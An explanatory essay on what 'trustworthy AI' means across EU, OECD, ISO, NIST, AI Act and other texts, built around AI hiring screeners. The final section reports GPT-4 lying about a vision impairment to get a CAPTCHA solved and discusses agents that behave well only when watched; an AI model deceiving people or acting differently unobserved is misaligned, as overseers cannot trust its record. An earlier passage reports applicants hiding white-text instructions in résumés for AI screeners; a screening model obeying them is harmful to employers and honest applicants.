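# Trustworthy and human-centric AI: what the terms mean and where safety, security, reliability and fairness conflict

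## Background: AI systems, errors, risks and kinds of policy document

Governments, standards bodies and companies use the term "trustworthy AI" for artificial intelligence with certain attributes, such as safety, security, reliability and fairness, though each has its own list. An AI system is trustworthy if it deserves trust, whether or not people trust it. "Human-centric AI", a term often used alongside "trustworthy AI", means AI that serves human interests, respects human rights or stays under human control, depending on the writer. Article 1 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, lists the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy AI as one of the law's purposes.

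### One hiring tool, five questions

The vendor pymetrics sold employers a tool that scored job applicants on how they played short online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed pymetrics' records from December 2018 to December 2022, which cover about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers. For each job, pymetrics trained a classifier (a program that sorts cases into classes) to tell the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The classifier then gave every applicant a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 meant "recommend". On average, about 42% of applications were not recommended, and a recruiter was unlikely to look at these because a position drew about 2,400 applications.

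Whether this tool was trustworthy depends on several things, including whether it worked. Bommasani and colleagues did not measure whether the people pymetrics recommended went on to do the job well, and the training data leave room for doubt because the negative examples were random profiles, not people who had failed at the work. There is better evidence about screeners that read résumés. For *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) generated pairs of résumés in which one candidate was plainly better qualified, then had nine language models pick between them. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, choosing correctly in 96% of pairs. When the two résumés differed by a single qualification, Llama 3.3 70B chose correctly in at most half of the pairs, mostly because it declined to choose.

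A tool that works on average can still harm some people. Of the people who applied for four positions that pymetrics screened, 10% were not recommended for any of them, more than one would expect if the four decisions had been independent. Long-term unemployment damages people's health and finances, and some people who keep failing the first screen stop looking for work.

People can also attack a screener. The pymetrics games leave little room for this, but résumés leave more, and applicants have begun to hide instructions to chatbots in them as white text on a white page. According to The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), the staffing firm ManpowerGroup finds hidden text in roughly 10% of the résumés it scans with AI, and the hiring platform Greenhouse estimates 1%. It is less clear whether the trick works. One graduate in that article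 went from one interview in about 60 applications to six in about 30 after trying it, while the recruiters in Built In's *Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won’t Fool Hiring Algorithms* think such text does not influence hiring software. One applicant's experience is weak evidence that the trick works, but the detection figures show that many people try it.

Whether the tool appears fair depends on whether its results are pooled or examined position by position. US regulators use a "four-fifths rule", under which a hiring process deserves scrutiny if it selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most-selected group and the gap is statistically significant. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White ones, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, about 11% of positions failed the test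 for Black applicants, and those positions had drawn 26% of all applications from Black applicants. As the same researchers explain in Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), pooling hides this because a tool that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs can still recommend that group at a similar overall rate to others. Only about 40% of applicants reported their race, so the true extent of the problem is uncertain and probably larger.

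Results for one model also do not carry over to the next. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 language models on pairs of job applications that were identical except for the name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, gave a positive answer 2.1 percentage points more often to applications with White-sounding names. Every later model showed either no significant gap or a gap of up to 3 points in the other direction.

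On paper, the recruiter can overrule the tool, but in practice people sometimes copy its bias and sometimes correct it. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people pick candidates for 16 jobs with simulated AI advice. The researchers set the level of racial bias in the advice, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). Without advice, participants chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates. With biased advice, they followed its preference up to 90% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), by contrast, AI recommendations scored at most 0.699 on a measure of gender fairness, while the shortlists recruiters made from them scored 0.791, slightly below the 0.813 for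 recruiters searching by hand.

The power to overrule also matters in deciding who is responsible for the result. Workday, which supplies software to more than 11,500 organisations, is defending a US lawsuit over its screening features. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reported the ruling that let the age claim proceed for a nationwide group, which more than 15,000 people have since joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company told the court in November 2026 that it was a software vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge".

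### Systems, models and agents

The draft European standard *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), repeats the AI Act's definition of an AI system almost word for word. An AI system is a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. It may keep adapting after its release.

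The model is the part of an AI system that makes inferences, a mathematical function whose parameters a developer has fitted to data. In the pymetrics case, the model turned game results into a number. The system also included the games, the cut-off at 0.5 and the screen on which a recruiter saw the outcome. Some clients preferred two grades of "recommend", or five tiers, so one model could be part of several different systems. Testing the model alone provides little information about how those differences affect applicants.

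Developers train a large language model on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, then usually train it further to follow instructions. It can read résumés even though nobody built it for that purpose. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), the Act classes such models as general-purpose AI and sets separate rules for them. An agent is an AI system in which a model chooses and carries out a series of actions in pursuit of a goal, with little instruction along the way. A screener that outputs a score affects applicants only if someone acts on the score, whereas an agent might read the application, look the candidate up online and send the rejection itself.

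### Errors and base rates

A screener can be wrong in two ways. It can recommend someone who would do the job badly, a false positive, or turn away someone who would do it well, a false negative. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 100 of them would do the job well. That share, 10%, is the base rate.

| | Would do the job well | Would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| Not recommended | 20 | 720 | 740 |
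| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The false negative rate is 20 out of 100 and the false positive rate is 180 out of 900, so both are 20%. Yet only 80 of the 260 people the tool recommends, or 31%, are suitable. This percentage depends on the share of applicants who are suitable as well as on the error rates. If half of the 1,000 applicants were suitable, a tool with the same error rates would recommend 400 suitable people and 100 unsuitable ones, and 80% of its recommendations would be right.

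Overall accuracy can mislead for the same reason. The tool in the table gets 800 cases out of 1,000 right, while a rule that rejected everybody would get 900 right and be useless. In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) therefore includes false positive and false negative rates among the accuracy measures to consider, and asks for test data that resemble the conditions of expected use. In hiring, an employer finds out about a bad hire within months but never sees how a rejected applicant would have done, so the employer's own records contain almost no evidence of false negatives.

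### Hazard and risk

Engineers separate the source of a harm from its likelihood. In CEN's draft, a hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard. Harm covers both injury to health and interference with fundamental rights, such as discrimination in hiring. A weakness in the system's defences counts as a hazard only if it is itself a source of harm. Risk combines the severity of a harm with its probability.

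In the pymetrics records, 42 models served more than one company. A shared model is a hazard because an applicant who fails it at one company will also fail it at the next. The hazardous situation arises when someone applies to both companies. Few people in the data did, so the risk from shared models was small, even though the harm to an individual could be serious. The wider risk came from different models that tended to agree. Bommasani and colleagues ran a sample of 939 applicants through 495 models and found no one whom every model rejected. Still, applicants would need about 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below one in a thousand, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

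Two risks calculated to be the same size can call for different treatment. If applicants can resubmit, a fault that loses one application in ten is a nuisance. It is far worse to shut one person in a thousand out of an occupation for years, yet this would barely change an average over all applicants.

### Policy documents and their force

Principles set out aims, like those the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted for AI in 2019. They guide governments and shape later texts, but companies are not legally required to follow them. Voluntary frameworks give more detail about methods. NIST's guidance, for example, is part of a framework that helps organisations identify and manage AI risks, and organisations can use as much of it as they like.

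Technical standards are more exact. Committees of experts write them, using the word "shall" to mark each requirement that a product or organisation must meet to claim conformity. CEN's draft, for example, deals with logging, the automatic recording of what a system does. Where a possible harm is irreversible, the provider shall keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. An auditor can check that, which is hard to do with a principle such as "be accountable". A standard has legal force only when a contract or a law refers to it. This often happens through procurement. When a hospital or ministry makes a standard a condition of its tender, every supplier that wants the contract must meet it.

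Laws apply whether or not a company wants the business, though how much they constrain companies in practice varies. New York City's Local Law 144 has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, but employers have decided for themselves whether it covers them. The AI Act classes recruitment tools as high-risk and requires risk management, data governance and human oversight. Those duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending regulation has postponed them to 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendments were mostly cosmetic and delayed the problem without fixing it.

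A harmonised standard is one that the European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write in support of a particular law. Once the Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A company can prove compliance in another way, but then it has to make the whole case itself. Following a standard that covers only logging therefore gives no presumption that the product meets requirements on fairness.

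This gives the committees a good deal of power, since in practice they decide what the law's broad words require. In November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness about their work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The committees also have little time. CEN sent its logging draft out for comment in May 2026 and plans to publish the standard at the end of May 2027, six months before the high-risk duties begin. The published standard will confer no presumption of conformity until the Official Journal cites it.

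### Trade-offs and shortcomings

NIST warns that there are usually trade-offs between attributes. The résumé experiment can illustrate the strict sense of "trade-off". Castleman and colleagues scored each model on its ability to pick the better-qualified candidate and its ability to decline to choose between two equally qualified candidates whose résumés signalled a different race or gender. Any choice between the equally qualified candidates would rest on something irrelevant. These are the results for five of the nine models on software-engineering jobs, with 1.00 as the best possible score.

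| Model | Picks the better candidate | Declines to choose between equals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.18 |

An employer who uses Llama 3.1 8B faces no trade-off, because switching to any other model in the table improves both scores. An employer who uses Claude Sonnet 4 does face one, because none of the nine models does better on both. Switching to Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, raises the score in the second column by 0.04 but lowers the score in the first by 0.03. Economists say that such an option lies on the Pareto frontier, which means that every alternative that is better in one respect is worse in another. GPT-5 misses the frontier by 0.01, a gap too small to mean much.

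The frontier depends on the task and on which models are available. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and a newer one could beat both leaders and remove the trade-off between them. For nursing jobs, Llama 3.3 70B is also on the frontier, with 0.59 on the first axis and 0.99 on the second, largely because it often refuses to choose. A program that refused every time would score 0 and 1.00 and would also be on the frontier in the software-engineering test, so being on the frontier does not prove that a model is good. A developer who defends an unfair system by saying that fairness reduces accuracy must first show that no available design would improve both.

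## How official documents define trustworthy AI

In the late 2010s, the kind of AI that governments wanted to encourage had several names. The UN's telecommunications agency promoted "AI for good". Researchers who met at Asilomar in California in 2017 signed principles for "beneficial AI", and some companies preferred "responsible AI", which describes developers' conduct more than the properties of their systems. "Trustworthy AI" spread after a European expert group defined it in detail in 2019. Many later documents used the phrase, but most gave a different list of attributes, and some did not define it.

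### The European expert group

In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 people from universities, companies and civil society to a High-Level Expert Group on AI and asked them for ethics guidelines. Their first draft, from December 2018, said that AI should have an "ethical purpose", which included respect for the law, and should be technically robust. The draft drew more than 500 comments. The final version, the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (April 2019), made the law a separate component, so that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. "Robust" covers a system's effects on society as well as its engineering. The experts considered each component necessary but not sufficient on its own.

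They began with four principles rooted in fundamental rights: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which means openness about what a system is for and how it reaches its results. From these they derived seven requirements:

- **Human agency and oversight:** the system helps people make informed decisions, and someone supervises it.
- **Technical robustness and safety:** it resists attack, has a fallback plan, and gives accurate, reliable and reproducible results.
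- **Privacy and data governance:** the provider protects personal data and controls its quality and who has access to it.
- **Transparency:** people know that they are dealing with AI, can trace its decisions and get explanations that suit them.
- **Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness:** the system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to everyone, regardless of disability.
- **Societal and environmental well-being:** it benefits all people, including future generations, and takes other living beings into account.
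- **Accountability:** auditors can examine the system, and people it harms can get redress.

The experts said this list was not exhaustive. They applied "trustworthy" to the people and processes around a system as well as to the system itself, so a well-built model run by a careless operator would not qualify.

The guidelines' categories overlap. Fairness is both a principle and a requirement, and robustness is both a component and part of a requirement. Lawfulness is also a component, but the guidelines give advice only on the other two components. In July 2020 the group turned the seven requirements into a self-assessment checklist, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, but completing it does not establish whether a system is legal.

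### The OECD and ISO

The OECD adopted its recommendation on AI about six weeks after the European guidelines came out. It has five principles for the "responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI":

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
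- accountability

The recommendation defines "AI system" and "stakeholders" but not "trustworthy". A reader has to infer that AI is trustworthy when the people who build and run it follow the principles. Member governments revised the text in May 2024, adding that developers and operators should address misinformation that AI amplifies, and that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm.

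The OECD's short list had wider international influence than the European one. In June 2019, ministers of the G20, a group of large economies, adopted principles drawn from it, again without defining "trustworthy". When the EU and the United States promised to develop trustworthy AI in a joint statement in Pittsburgh in 2021, they cited the OECD recommendation, even though the EU had its own detailed guidelines. The OECD text's generality probably helped, because governments that disagree about details can more easily sign a general text.

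ISO/IEC TR 24028 (2020), a technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. The definition covers services, data and organisations as well as products. Which characteristics are relevant depends on the product and its context, and a note to the definition lists examples, including reliability, security, privacy, safety, transparency and usability. Fairness is not among the examples, though the report discusses bias elsewhere.

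The word "verifiable" rules out promises that nobody can check, an advantage over most statements of principle. However, the definition does not specify whose expectations count, or what to do when stakeholders' expectations conflict. A technical report also contains no requirements, so no auditor can certify that a product conforms to it.

### NIST's seven characteristics

In 2020 the US Congress directed NIST to write its voluntary framework, and the agency released it in January 2023. NIST (2023) intended it for organisations of any size and in any sector. Its seven characteristics of a trustworthy system are:

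- validity and reliability
- safety
- security, together with resilience, the ability to recover from unexpected events
- accountability and transparency
- explainability and interpretability, which help people understand how and why the system reached a result
- protection of privacy
- fairness, including the control of harmful bias

NIST calls "valid and reliable" a necessary condition of trustworthiness and draws it as the base of the other characteristics in its diagram. A system is valid if there is objective evidence that it meets the requirements for a specific intended use. A hiring tool that predicts success in warehouse work may therefore be valid for warehouse jobs but not for office jobs. NIST places "accountable and transparent" beside the other characteristics because it relates to all of them. Organisations have to balance the characteristics according to context, and NIST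 leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement.

The American and European lists cover much of the same ground but divide it differently. The European experts put accuracy, reliability, safety and security into one requirement, while NIST spreads them over three characteristics. A company that counted the items its system satisfied would therefore get a different score from each list. Human oversight is one of the European requirements, whereas NIST mentions human intervention mainly as a means to safety. NIST's seven characteristics include no counterpart to lawfulness or to societal and environmental well-being.

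### The AI Act

The aims in Article 1 of the AI Act include promoting "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, maintaining a working internal market, supporting innovation, and ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. Article 3 defines many of the Act's terms, but not "trustworthy".

Recital 27 comes closest to an explanation. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the articles of an EU law, and they guide its interpretation without creating duties. Recital 27 repeats the expert group's seven items but calls them "non-binding ethical principles", whereas the group had called them requirements. It recommends that developers apply these principles when possible and that voluntary codes of conduct use them as a basis.

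The AI Act turned much of the expert group's list into legal requirements for high-risk systems. Providers must manage risks, check their data, keep documentation and logs, give users adequate information, make human oversight possible and reach appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act has no separate article on fairness and addresses it mainly by requiring providers to examine data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. Measures to support environmental well-being are largely voluntary. A system can therefore comply with every binding rule in the Act without meeting the expert group's definition of trustworthy AI.

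### "Safe, secure and trustworthy"

In October 2023 the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, published guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced AI. The stated aim was to promote "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI". This wording suggests that safety and security are separate from trustworthiness, whereas NIST and the European experts treat them as parts of it. The G7 texts set out actions such as testing for risks before release, reporting incidents and investing in security, but they do not explain what "trustworthy" adds to "safe" and "secure".

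The UN General Assembly used the same three words in March 2024, when it adopted a resolution on AI for sustainable development without a vote. This text does describe safe, secure and trustworthy systems, as ones that are human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive and responsible, protect privacy, respect human rights and international law, and serve sustainable development. The resolution excludes military AI. Its description doesn't explicitly mention resistance to attack or the prevention of physical harm, which is odd for a definition of "safe" and "secure".

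In Chinese official texts, "trustworthy" appears most often together with control. China's Ministry of Science and Technology published the *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence* in 2021. One of its six basic norms is to ensure that AI is "controllable and trustworthy". Under this norm, people keep full power to make their own decisions and may refuse an AI service, leave an interaction at any time and suspend the system's operation. Fairness, privacy and accountability belong to separate norms, whereas NIST includes them in trustworthiness. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 also calls for trustworthy technologies that people can review, monitor and trace.

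### The definitions compared

| Document | What the word applies to | Open or closed list | Necessary or weighed | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU expert group, 2019 | Systems, and the people and processes around them | Open | All three components necessary; seven requirements of equal importance, applied in context | None; the AI Act cites it in a recital |
| OECD, 2019 and 2024 | AI systems, through the conduct of those who build and run them | Five fixed principles | Read together as a whole | Non-binding recommendation |
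| ISO/IEC TR 24028, 2020 | Products, services, technology, data, organisations | Open | Depends on stakeholders and context | None |
| NIST, 2023 | AI systems | Seven fixed characteristics | "Valid and reliable" necessary, the rest balanced | Voluntary |
| AI Act, 2024 | AI; term undefined | Fixed duties for high-risk systems | Every applicable duty necessary | Binding |
| G7, 2023 | AI; principles address its developers | Open | No general rule | Voluntary |
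| UN General Assembly, 2024 | Non-military AI systems | One descriptive sentence | No rule | Non-binding |
| China's ethical norms, 2021 | AI, as one of six norms | Not itself a list | No rule | Guidance |

Some texts in the table, including the only binding one, do not define "trustworthy", so readers cannot settle its meaning by looking it up in the law.

### One hiring tool under three lists

Suppose an employer screens applicants for office jobs with an online game that rewards fast reactions. The tool is well protected against tampering. Of 1,000 applicants, 50 have a disability that slows their reactions. The tool judges only 30 of these 50 correctly (60%), compared with 874 of the other 950 (92%). Most of its mistakes about the 50 are rejections of people who would do the job well. The employer looks only at the tool's overall accuracy, which is 904 out of 1,000, and is satisfied.

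The tool is not trustworthy under the European expert group's definition. It fails the non-discrimination requirement, which specifically covers access regardless of disability, and good security does not make up for that. It may also fail on lawfulness. Under the EU's Employment Equality Directive of 2000, an employer must objectively justify a neutral-looking test that puts disabled people at a particular disadvantage, and must make reasonable accommodation for them. An employer would struggle to justify a reaction test for desk work.

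NIST's framework is less definite. NIST calls highly secure but unfair systems undesirable, and warns that a system with balanced results across demographic groups may still be inaccessible to people with disabilities. The framework also treats trustworthiness as a matter of degree, "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". The tool is therefore weak on fairness and the employer ought to address this, but there is no threshold below which the tool stops being trustworthy unless the employer sets one.

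On a stricter reading of the same framework, if reaction speed has little to do with office work, the tool is not valid for the 50 disabled applicants, and validity is the one characteristic NIST treats as necessary. But someone would have to break the accuracy figure down by group to find this, and NIST says only that measurements "may include" such a breakdown.

Under ISO/IEC TR 24028, whether the tool is trustworthy depends on who counts as a stakeholder. The employer expects accuracy and security and can verify both, so the tool is trustworthy for the employer. On any natural reading, applicants are stakeholders too, and a disabled applicant expects a fair chance, which the tool does not provide. The definition has no rule for combining the two answers, and applicants rarely have the data they would need to verify anything.

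The disagreement matters because a vendor can choose which document to cite. It can advertise a product as "trustworthy AI" if the product "meets its customers' verified expectations" or if it "meets all seven requirements of the EU guidelines", although these are very different claims.

### How researchers and governments use the terms

Shared vocabulary helps only if people use it in the same way. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied how trustworthy-AI terms are used, first in research papers and then in government policy. *Trust Issues* (Toney-Wails, Curlee and Probasco, 2024) combines the two studies. The researchers used a classifier to find about 2.3 million AI papers from 2010 to 2021 in a collection of 184 million documents. Of these papers, 322,209, or about 14%, had at least one of 13 terms, such as "reliability" or "fairness",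 in the title or abstract. Most of the terms came from NIST's framework. For each term, the researchers read the titles and abstracts of the 50 most-cited papers from 2021, 650 in all, and compared the usage with NIST's.

| Term | How the 50 most-cited papers used it |
|---|---|
| Reliability | More than half in NIST's sense; about a third on using AI to make something else reliable, such as a tunnel-boring machine |
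| Safety | About half in NIST's sense; the rest on using AI to make other things safer |
| Security | Mostly AI as a tool for security research; only a few on the security of AI itself |
| Resilience | Two-thirds in NIST's sense; others on subjects such as climate, supply chains and the health of pigs |
| Bias | Nearly two-thirds in a technical sense, such as the "weights and biases" of a model; a third on racial or gender bias |
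| Accountability | Mostly studies of the concept, with few proposals for achieving it |

The exact shares are somewhat uncertain. CSET's summary of the same work describes researchers as evenly split on "bias" and most of the security papers as matching NIST's usage. Deciding how a word is used in an abstract takes some judgement, and 50 highly cited papers are not a representative sample. The broad result is still convincing. A ministry that counts papers on "AI safety" or "AI security" to estimate how much work goes into trustworthy systems will overestimate it, because many of the papers are about using AI to protect something else.

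In 2021 "reliability" appeared in 14,812 papers and "accountability" in only 276, although accountability is one of the most common terms in policy documents. Part of the gap may exist because engineers can measure reliability in an experiment, while accountability depends on institutions. Only 12% of the papers that mentioned any of the keywords mentioned more than one, so most research of the period dealt with one attribute at a time. The data end before ChatGPT was released, and the proportions may have changed since.

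For the policy half, Toney-Wails and colleagues annotated ten documents from Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six terms appeared consistently: accountability, explainability, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. The governments agreed on the general meaning of all six but differed on details that a company would have to build into a product:

- **Explanations:** Every country except Japan expected people affected by a decision to receive an explanation. The UK wanted them to be able to discuss it with a competent person, and Canada also wanted an explanation of the training data.
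- **Fairness:** Four countries linked fairness to discrimination. Canada relied instead on procedural fairness, an established legal idea that entitles applicants to an impartial decision-maker, a hearing and reasons.
- **Privacy:** Only the United States brought intellectual property into it, and only the UK emphasised collecting no more data than necessary.
- **Disclosure:** All five wanted people to know when they were dealing with AI, but Canada made an exception for decisions with brief and reversible effects.

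The disabled applicant in the hiring example would find support in the Canadian documents for a complaint about receiving no reasons or having no chance to respond. The other four countries' documents would support a complaint about discrimination.

CSET concluded that such differences are not serious disagreements now but could become a problem as countries turn principles into regulations. For example, one country might require an explanation to include data that another wants to keep out for privacy or security reasons. However, the choice of countries favours agreement because all five are close allies and follow the OECD recommendation. The sample includes neither China nor any EU member state.

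### Revisions to the NIST framework

The definitions are still changing. On 23 July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan that instructed NIST to revise its framework "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". NIST (2026) still listed the revised framework as a future task in March 2026. In April it released a concept note for a related guide to trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, and over the summer its website still described the revision as in progress. Organisations continue to use version 1.0.

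The instruction may change the seven characteristics less than it seems, because the chapter that sets them out does not mention misinformation or climate change. The wording most likely to change is a sentence that describes fairness as a concern for "equality and equity" and a passage that recommends more diverse input from interested parties. The instruction does not name fairness or bias, so the seventh characteristic could stay with a narrower explanation. If the revision extends to the supplement on generative AI that NIST published in July 2024, that document could lose more text, because it treats false information and environmental impact as risks in their own right. The American text is also becoming less like the OECD's, to which governments added misinformation only a year before the Action Plan.

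On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in most official documents. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the order uses the existing legal definition of AI, so for now the new term covers the same systems and no duties change. NIST has retitled its main AI page *Super intelligence*, but the page still links to the "AI Risk Management Framework".

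### The AI Act's timetable

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its formal name is Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and it took effect on 27 July, days before the high-risk duties would have begun. The Act now applies in these stages:

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans on certain uses of AI |
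| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; the Commission's power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that generates non-consensual intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by generative systems already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for most stand-alone high-risk systems, including recruitment tools |
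| 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products; the Act takes full effect |

The December 2026 changes came into force only days ago. *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again* (2026), from THEMIS 5.0, an EU research project on trustworthiness, points out that a mark on AI-generated content tells people where the content came from but not whether it is accurate.

Because of the delay, a disabled applicant assessed by the hiring tool in the EU can rely on employment and data protection law, but not on the Act's high-risk duties, until December 2027. Those duties may then fall on employers as well as their suppliers. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, notes that a company takes on a provider's obligations if it puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system, substantially modifies one or adapts another system to a high-risk use. An employer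 that adapts a general chatbot to screen job applications could take on these obligations.

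## Whether an AI system can be trusted or only relied on

The official lists describe what AI must be like to deserve trust but barely explain what trust is. Some philosophers think the phrase "trustworthy AI" is a mistake because people can trust only other people and can at most rely on machines.

### Trust, reliance and well-placed trust

The philosopher Annette Baier pointed out in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that we can still rely on people we no longer trust. After someone has poisoned food in a local shop, a customer who has no choice but to keep buying there may no longer trust the other shoppers, but can rely on their fear of the new security guards. For Baier, trusting people means depending on their good will, while relying on them requires only a dependable habit, or a motive such as fear that can exist alongside ill will.

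Trust also differs from mere reliance because it can be betrayed as well as disappointed. Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have felt disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because they were relying on his routine and not on his good will. Similarly, a job applicant rejected by a faulty screening tool has no reason to feel betrayed by the tool, but may well feel betrayed by an employer who knew about the fault and used the tool anyway.

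Good will alone does not make someone trustworthy. In Baier's account, we entrust particular things to particular people, who have some discretion over how to look after them. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, even if they meant well.

In *In AI We Trust*, the philosopher Mark Ryan (2020) quotes Onora O'Neill's observation that deceivers can attract trust and trustworthy people can be denied it. For O'Neill, the sensible aim is therefore well-placed trust, meaning trust in those who deserve it and not in others. More trust is not an improvement in itself. In the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues, trusting the biased advice more would have made participants' choices worse.

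Evidence of trustworthiness does not always raise trust. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, recount an example from O'Neill. The UK introduced annual reports to Parliament on the use of animals in research, and this openness seems only to have increased public mistrust of scientists and drug companies. That does not prove the reports failed, since people who know more about the experiments may have better grounds for their mistrust.

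### The case against "trustworthy AI"

Ryan, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the philosopher Thomas Metzinger each reject the idea that a machine can be trustworthy. Put together, their argument runs as follows:

1. People can trust only an agent that has motives of the right kind or can bear responsibility.
2. AI systems have no such motives and cannot bear responsibility.
3. So people cannot trust AI systems, and "trustworthy" is the wrong word for them.
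4. Using the word misleads people about the machines and shifts responsibility away from the makers.

Ryan gives the most detailed version, comparing three accounts of trust. All three involve confidence in someone, a belief in their competence, and vulnerability to what they do. The "rational" account adds nothing to these, so trust is a prediction about behaviour. The "affective" account adds good will, and the "normative" account adds a commitment that the trusted person ought to honour. Ryan accepts that AI can satisfy the rational account but argues that this account describes only reliance.

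Bryson (2018), in *AI & Global Governance*, defines trust as a relationship between peers in which one party believes the other's promises. Bryson argues that only other software could be a peer of AI, and that software does not trust. Metzinger, a member of the European expert group that wrote the 2019 guidelines, calls their guiding idea "conceptual nonsense" in an op-ed excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. He argues that good, robust AI would only help an untrustworthy company behave unethically more effectively.

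### Does trust require motives or responsibility?

To show that predicting someone's behaviour is not enough for trust, Ryan borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The staff can rely on him but do not trust him. Ryan also notes that people who make peace treaties sometimes trust a party with a bad record. According to O'Neill, competent people with the same evidence should agree about how reliable someone is, but need not agree about whether to trust that person.

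These examples are good evidence that trust and reliance are different attitudes, but weaker evidence about how the word "trustworthy" should be used, since many people apply it more loosely. In a survey of Africans' ideas of trust, *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* (2025), 29 respondents described trust only in terms of people, while others used phrases such as "human or machine". Ryan would call trust in a machine misplaced. But the ISO/IEC definition of trustworthiness, a verifiable ability to meet stakeholders' expectations, does not require motives. A standards committee that calls a machine trustworthy in this sense is not mistaken, though readers may take the word to mean more.

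Bryson's condition is harder to defend. If "peer" means an equal in knowledge or power, it is too strict, since patients trust doctors and passengers trust pilots. If it means only a fellow person, her premise is much the same as Ryan's.

### Do AI systems lack both?

Ryan wrote about narrow AI, systems for limited tasks, and in 2020 he considered anything more general speculative. He argues that a narrow system may do what a user wants, but the outcome does not matter to it, and the thought that someone is counting on it cannot motivate it. He discusses a story by the philosopher Herman Tavani about a robot chauffeur that refuses to run a red light on the way to hospital. Tavani felt let down by the robot but thought it unfair to call this betrayal, because its programming left it no freedom to do otherwise.

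This explanation fits present-day agents less well. Developers train them instead of writing out each decision in advance, and the agents plan their own steps. They can also deceive. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4, during a safety test, told a worker it had a vision impairment so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA for it. A system that does this has something that functions as a goal and some representation of what the other person believes. It is therefore no longer plausible that AI systems have no motives in any sense.

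However, a system can have a goal without having good will. A successful lie is no evidence that the system cares about the people who depend on it, or that blaming the system would be fair. Deceptive agents weaken the claim that AI has no motives, but they do not show that AI has the motives Baier and Ryan think trust requires.

We usually rely on a machine because its past performance predicts its future performance. An agent that behaves well only when it expects someone to check, like the sexist employer, is harder to rely on because its record may be a poor guide to what it does unobserved. Its users have reason to ask about its goals even if they never trust it in Baier's sense.

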